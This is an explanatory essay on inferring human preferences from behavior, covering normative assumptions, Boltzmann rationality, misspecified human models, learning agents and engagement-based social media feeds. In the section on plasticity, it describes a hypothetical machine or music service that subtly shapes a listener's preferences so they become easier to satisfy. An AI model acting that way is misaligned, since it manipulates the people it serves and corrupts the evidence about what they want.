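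Armstrong agrees that Kasparov was trying to win. But Armstrong has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter to encourage her, and sometimes failed because she missed the opportunity he left her. An observer can tell the two cases apart only by knowing what it means to play for $700,000 or to play with a child.

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, include beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The contrary salad-lover seems absurd because nearly everyone makes the same assumptions. Everyday examples in the post *humans interpreting humans* include the assumptions that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying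 out long-term plans.

This explanation is compatible with Russell's practical point, since a machine with the same assumptions could draw the same conclusions. But someone still has to give the machine those assumptions or a way to acquire them.

### Learning the planner from data

One option is for the machine to learn how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate their planning and used it to infer their rewards. They measured how much of the maximum reward a machine could earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

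A method that assumed people were perfectly rational earned 67 percent on average, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 80 percent. A network that first learned from tasks with known rewards earned about 90 percent. Another version that had no known rewards but started out imitating a perfectly rational planner earned 86 percent. Without that starting point, it earned only 3 percent.

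Yet the version that earned 3 percent predicted behavior better. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72 percent of their actions in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that started near rationality. As the theorem allows, it could predict much of what people would do despite having learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

Shah and colleagues considered their results mixed, because the networks planned imprecisely. With a perfectly rational person, an exact planner earned 98 percent, while the learned planners earned around 87 percent. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by not modeling the planner. Its network trains on examples of behavior paired with known rewards, and learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In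 simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from even very bad demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. But the people it later observes must behave in the same ways as those in its training data.

Both methods rely on normative assumptions. Starting near rationality assumes that people are mostly good at getting what they want. Using known rewards assumes that somebody already knows what people wanted in some cases. An experimenter can arrange this by paying volunteers to reach a particular square, but nobody knows the true rewards of careers or marriages.

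### Looking inside the agent

Another option is to examine the reasoning behind a choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of hidden cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet instead of giving up the hand. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions for this hand.

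If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she probably wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is *below* one half, she probably wants Bob to win.

This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. Brains have no named variables, so a scientist would have to decide which activity represents a belief and which a desire. They could compare brain activity with what people say and do, but interpreting that evidence would again require normative assumptions. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards is a simpler test, but interpreting her play would require such assumptions too.

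### Language models as a source of assumptions

In his later post, Armstrong proposes getting the assumptions from language models, which learn from text full of people explaining one another's behavior. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a weak move with his queen, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did when the opponent was Deep Blue, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter when she was the opponent.

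Larger experiments support this idea. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked language models to infer people's preferences from their choices. Inferences by OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.97 with those people drew from the same choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But when GPT-4o predicted which of two gambles people would take, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that choice. Psychologists had already found that people expect others to be more rational than they are, so the models seem to have learned this mistake along with the assumptions people share.

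Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, ran something close to Russell's two-film test. They showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same stories before the survey's results were public. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. They could not establish whether a model can reveal a particular individual's preferences. The study also uses people's answers as the standard, so it cannot show how well those answers reflect what people want.

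Models have had more trouble inferring preferences from physical actions. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, then one of the strongest models that can interpret images, correctly identified about 63 percent of people's preferences between options and 52 percent of their preferences about sequences. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) takes another approach, using a language model as the human model. The language model suggests what someone might want and estimates how likely each action would be in each case, and Bayes' rule then combines these estimates with the observed actions.

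These results do not contradict the theorem. Human writing is also behavior, and some planner could explain all of it even if none of it were sincere. A machine that learns from people's explanations of one another has to assume that those explanations are roughly right. This is still a normative assumption, but it takes only a sentence to state. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that if a machine already understands human concepts, pointing it to a suitable collection of material might be enough. But he warns that the machine would have to use words such as "flourishing" in the same sense as people do, and apply them to new situations as people would. Some readers replied that sufficiently capable models would do this anyway.

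### What this means for the third principle

Behavior can still be the source of evidence about preferences, as Russell's third principle requires, but something else has to determine how a machine interprets it. In the coffee example, each cup counted as evidence only because the model of the human already assumed that people tend to choose what they like. A machine that is also unsure about the planner, the process that turns preferences into choices, can't rely on that assumption. A rational person who prefers cake and a contrary person who prefers salad are both certain to take the cake. Seeing someone take cake, however many times, therefore leaves the machine with the same odds between these two explanations as it started with, and those starting odds have to come from a normative assumption.

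## What happens when people err, learn or are influenced

Any machine that learns from behavior needs a model of humans, and no such model will be exactly right. Russell's 2022 essay illustrates the danger with chess. A player who loses has made a mistake, a move after which the opponent could force a win. If a machine assumed that the player was perfectly rational, it might conclude that they wanted to lose, because better moves were available. Russell argues that machines must take into account how people actually think. A chess player can examine only a small fraction of the possible continuations, so a losing move can look like a good one.

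Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In chess, the chance of a blunder also depends on how hard the position is. A machine using the Boltzmann formula could therefore treat a player's disastrous move in a difficult position as strong evidence that the player didn't much mind losing.

Russell adds that people cope with their limited computing power by organizing what they do into layers. Someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction, then chooses the words, then presses the keys, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. To interpret any one action, a machine probably has to identify the larger task that the action belongs to. For example, if a writer stops typing for an hour to read, a machine that ignored the larger task could wrongly infer that the writer had lost interest in the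 essay.

### Why more data does not cure a bias

Suppose a shopper prefers snack A to snack B by 1 unit of utility but picks B 70 percent of the time because B is next to the checkout. A machine starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the shopper prefers A by 1 or prefers B by 1. It assumes the shopper is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

As in the coffee example, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7. In ten typical choices, the shopper picks B seven times and A three times. The three As cancel three of the Bs, and the remaining four Bs reduce the probability of the truth from 50 percent to 1.8 percent. After 100 choices, 40 Bs are left over, and the probability falls to about 4 in a billion billion.

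Making the machine less confident in people's rationality only delays this. With β at 0.1, the machine needs 100 choices instead of ten to reach 1.8 percent. Less frequent mistakes do less harm. If the shopper picked B only 40 percent of the time, the machine would eventually settle on the right hypothesis.

A second machine could infer the shopper's true preference from the same data if it knew how the checkout affects people. Suppose it expects shoppers who prefer A to choose B 70 percent of the time, and shoppers who prefer B to choose B 90 percent of the time. Three As in ten choices then favor the correct conclusion, that the shopper prefers A, by more than 4 to 1. A hundred choices in the same proportion favor it by millions to one.

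### Early simulations of biased people

Researchers first used simulated people with many different biases to measure how much a wrong model of human behavior worsens a machine's inferences about preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that real volunteers would be unsuitable because an experimenter cannot choose a volunteer's biases, and cannot check the machine's answer without already knowing what the volunteer wants.

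"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" starts from the equation a perfectly rational agent would use to value its options and changes one part at a time to simulate biased people. Some of these simulated people were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some felt losses more strongly than gains. In small random worlds with ten situations and two actions, a machine that knew the exact bias tried to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had.

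With enough data, every kind of bias except the one based on losses and gains made the person more informative than a rational person at some setting. In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed, so the machine learned almost nothing about which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. This driver's behavior gave the machine about half of the information it needed to identify the preferences.

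The benefit disappeared when the machine had the wrong model. If it assumed Boltzmann rationality when people had some other bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In one case, a person walked to a small nearby reward because they did not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The machine inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much to them as the larger one. Across the random worlds, using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases did when the model was right.

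Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model was often good enough. A machine that modeled people as short-sighted did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even when it had the degree or form of short-sightedness wrong. These tests used small simulated worlds, but a Boltzmann-type model also did badly in the Minecraft experiments.

### How small errors in the model can matter

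Even if a roughly correct model is often good enough, it may not always be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one on this question.

The discouraging result concerns tasks in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of human behavior and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose preferences the machine gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing how likely they are to take the exact actions in the data while leaving the rest of their behavior unchanged. For example, they might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees, but not by 12.2 or 12.4. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so precisely.

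The encouraging result sets a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as an option becomes more valuable to someone, an alternative that has started to lose favor never regains it. If the assumption holds, halving the model's error halves the limit. The example of the shopper at the checkout is consistent with this limit because the machine's model had a large error. It predicted that someone who preferred A would pick it 73 percent of the time, but the real figure was 30 percent.

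Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails, but their experiments with several common biases were consistent with the encouraging result. They also recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game, and had a machine infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the machine's model of the player from near-perfect to an imitation of these people, its estimates of the pad's position steadily improved.

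Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved a much more pessimistic result. They call a human model continuous if small changes in preferences produce only small changes in behavior, as in Boltzmann rationality. With any continuous model, however slightly a person's behavior deviates from what the model predicts, the machine could infer preferences that rank the person's possible policies in the opposite order to the true ones.

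The two results are compatible, partly because they measure error differently. Suppose two people each pick A one percentage point less often than the Boltzmann formula predicts:

| True preference for A over B | Predicted share of As | Actual share of As | Inferred preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.11% | 72.11% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 49.25% | −0.03 |

The machine's estimate is off by about 0.05 for the first person and 0.04 for the second. Hong and colleagues measure this error, which is small in both cases. Skalse and Abate measure whether the machine ranks policies correctly, and for the second person it ranks them in reverse order.

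The second person is typical of the cases behind the theorem. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that their basic proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which they accept may be unlikely. They also prove that requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not remove the problem. Adding 5 to every reward changes no choice, so large rewards can still describe someone who is almost indifferent.

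Getting the ranking backwards does very little harm to someone who is almost indifferent. But people's choices also look nearly random when they care a great deal and can't tell which option is better, as when a patient chooses between two unfamiliar drugs. Weak preferences and a low β have the same effect on behavior in the Boltzmann formula, so a machine could infer the reverse of a preference that matters very much.

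Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow for several, which they say is usual in practice. This matters when the machine is wrong about a person's discount factor, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose someone can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Any reward function can be changed by adding 90 for going to the stop and subtracting 100 for continuing from it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so we can't tell from the person's behavior which version is true. At 0.95, they leave a difference of −5, which may be enough to change the best route.

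Hong and colleagues prove that a small error about the discount rate does limited harm, while Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error removes any useful guarantee. The same is true of small errors about what the person's actions lead to. An error about β is much safer, because if people follow the Boltzmann formula, a machine with the wrong β still ranks their policies correctly.

Skalse and Abate's results rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct model of human behavior will give nearly correct preferences, but they do not show that failure is likely. A model fails their definition of safety if even one pair of reward functions violates it, however improbable that pair is. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data.

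### People who are still finding out what they like

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. Someone new to film may try westerns, comedies and horror before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommender system that treated every early choice as a settled preference would misjudge their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026), a theoretical paper that Russell co-wrote, examines what a machine can infer from someone who is still learning.

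The first case is a *no-regret learner*, someone whose average regret per choice shrinks toward zero. This person may explore in any way, as long as poor choices eventually become a negligible share of the total. The machine can then find the best option by simply guessing that whatever the person chose last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own.

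The machine cannot, in general, learn how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and hate all other films, or they may like all films equally and watch thrillers out of habit. Either way, they have no regret and the machine observes the same behavior, so when no thrillers are available, it has no basis for choosing what to suggest.

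A Boltzmann learner reveals more. This person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimates of how much they like each option, and these estimates approach the truth over time. Because they still sometimes pick options they like less, the machine can use the formula to calculate how much more they like one option than another from how often they choose each. If β is 1 and the person settles into watching thrillers 73 percent of the time and comedies 27 percent, the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

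Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this method's average error shrinks toward zero as choices accumulate, when error is measured by the worst mistake about any one option. They conjecture, but have not proved, similar results for two other measures of error. The proof assumes that the machine knows the correct β, that the person tries every option at least once, and that the person's estimates become accurate. The researchers acknowledge that real people, whose reasoning is limited, may not meet the last condition.

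Chan and colleagues found that imperfect behavior can be more informative than perfect behavior. Someone who always picks the best option reveals only which one it is, but occasional other choices also reveal something about how the options compare. The machine can only use this information if it knows why the person doesn't always pick the best option. For example, someone who watches a comedy to find out whether they like comedies is not showing how much they already like them.

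### When the machine changes the person

People can discover preferences they already have, but their preferences can also change, which Russell calls plasticity. He considers plasticity essential to human life because newborns lack the rich preferences of adults. He suggests that people acquire many of their preferences by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting ones that would explain the behavior of those around them.

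Because people's preferences can change, it is unclear whether a machine should satisfy the preferences a person has today, those the same person will have in 13 years, or some average over time. Russell also warns that a machine might cheat by subtly influencing someone's surroundings so that their preferences gradually become easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to comply with those in power.

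Suppose a music service can play either songs that a listener values at 6 or repetitive songs that the listener values at 3 now but will value at 9 after a few months of hearing little else. If the service scores itself by the listener's later preferences, it will choose the repetitive songs. The listener will then play them all day, which will seem to confirm that the choice was right. This evidence is real, but the service helped to produce it. One of the July 2026 papers on assistance games assumes that such influence does not occur.

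Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this problem in an appendix, where they use planners and reward functions to express what it would mean for a machine to override someone's preferences. If the service has changed only the listener's planner, for instance by creating a habit, the listener still wants the better songs but now fails to choose them. If it has changed the reward function, the listener now wants the repetitive ones. Or the listener may have liked such songs all along and never heard enough of them. By their earlier theorem, the listener's behavior fits all three descriptions, so deciding whether the service manipulated anyone also requires a normative assumption.

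### What people click and what they say they want

Most social media feeds rank posts by predicting what each user will engage with, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering. This treats engagement, on a large scale, as evidence of what people want to see, but that evidence can be misleading.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user these posts in random order and asked, for each post, whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

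Overall, users valued the algorithm's posts only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a common measure of how much answers vary). They valued the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the algorithm's political posts expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A machine that relied on engagement would infer that users were getting what they wanted, even though they said they valued the algorithm's political posts less.

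These effects are modest, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also compared feeds at a single point in time, so it shows a gap between engagement and stated preferences, but not that the feed changed anyone's preferences. Milli and colleagues note that a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on users' hostility toward the other political side. Russell's concern about machines molding preferences is plausible, but this evidence does not confirm it.

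In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users. They describe engagement as at best an indirect sign of the values people say they hold.

Answering a survey is also behavior in Russell's broad sense, so the audit does not refute the third principle. The Twitter users gave two kinds of evidence, and the algorithm's designers relied too heavily on one of them. But this leaves open how much weight each kind should get when they conflict.

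Suppose a machine multiplies the odds that a user wants angry political posts by 3 each time the user clicks on one, and divides them by 5 each time the user answers "no" in a survey. Starting from even odds, one click and one "no" make the odds 3 to 5 that the user wants such posts. A second click makes them 9 to 5. Since platforms record far more clicks than survey answers, the clicks will nearly always outweigh the answers, even though each answer counts for more than a click. If one habit causes all the clicks, the machine should not count each of them as new evidence, but it needs a model of human behavior to make that correction.

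Giving more weight to what people say also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues reordered about 20 posts for each user by what the user said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side. It contained less hostility toward the user's own side and about as much toward the other. Some users may really want a feed like that, while others might reject it if they saw what it left out. People may also give the answers they think a researcher wants to hear. Asking them which kind of evidence to trust would produce another statement, which the machine would again have to weigh against what they do.
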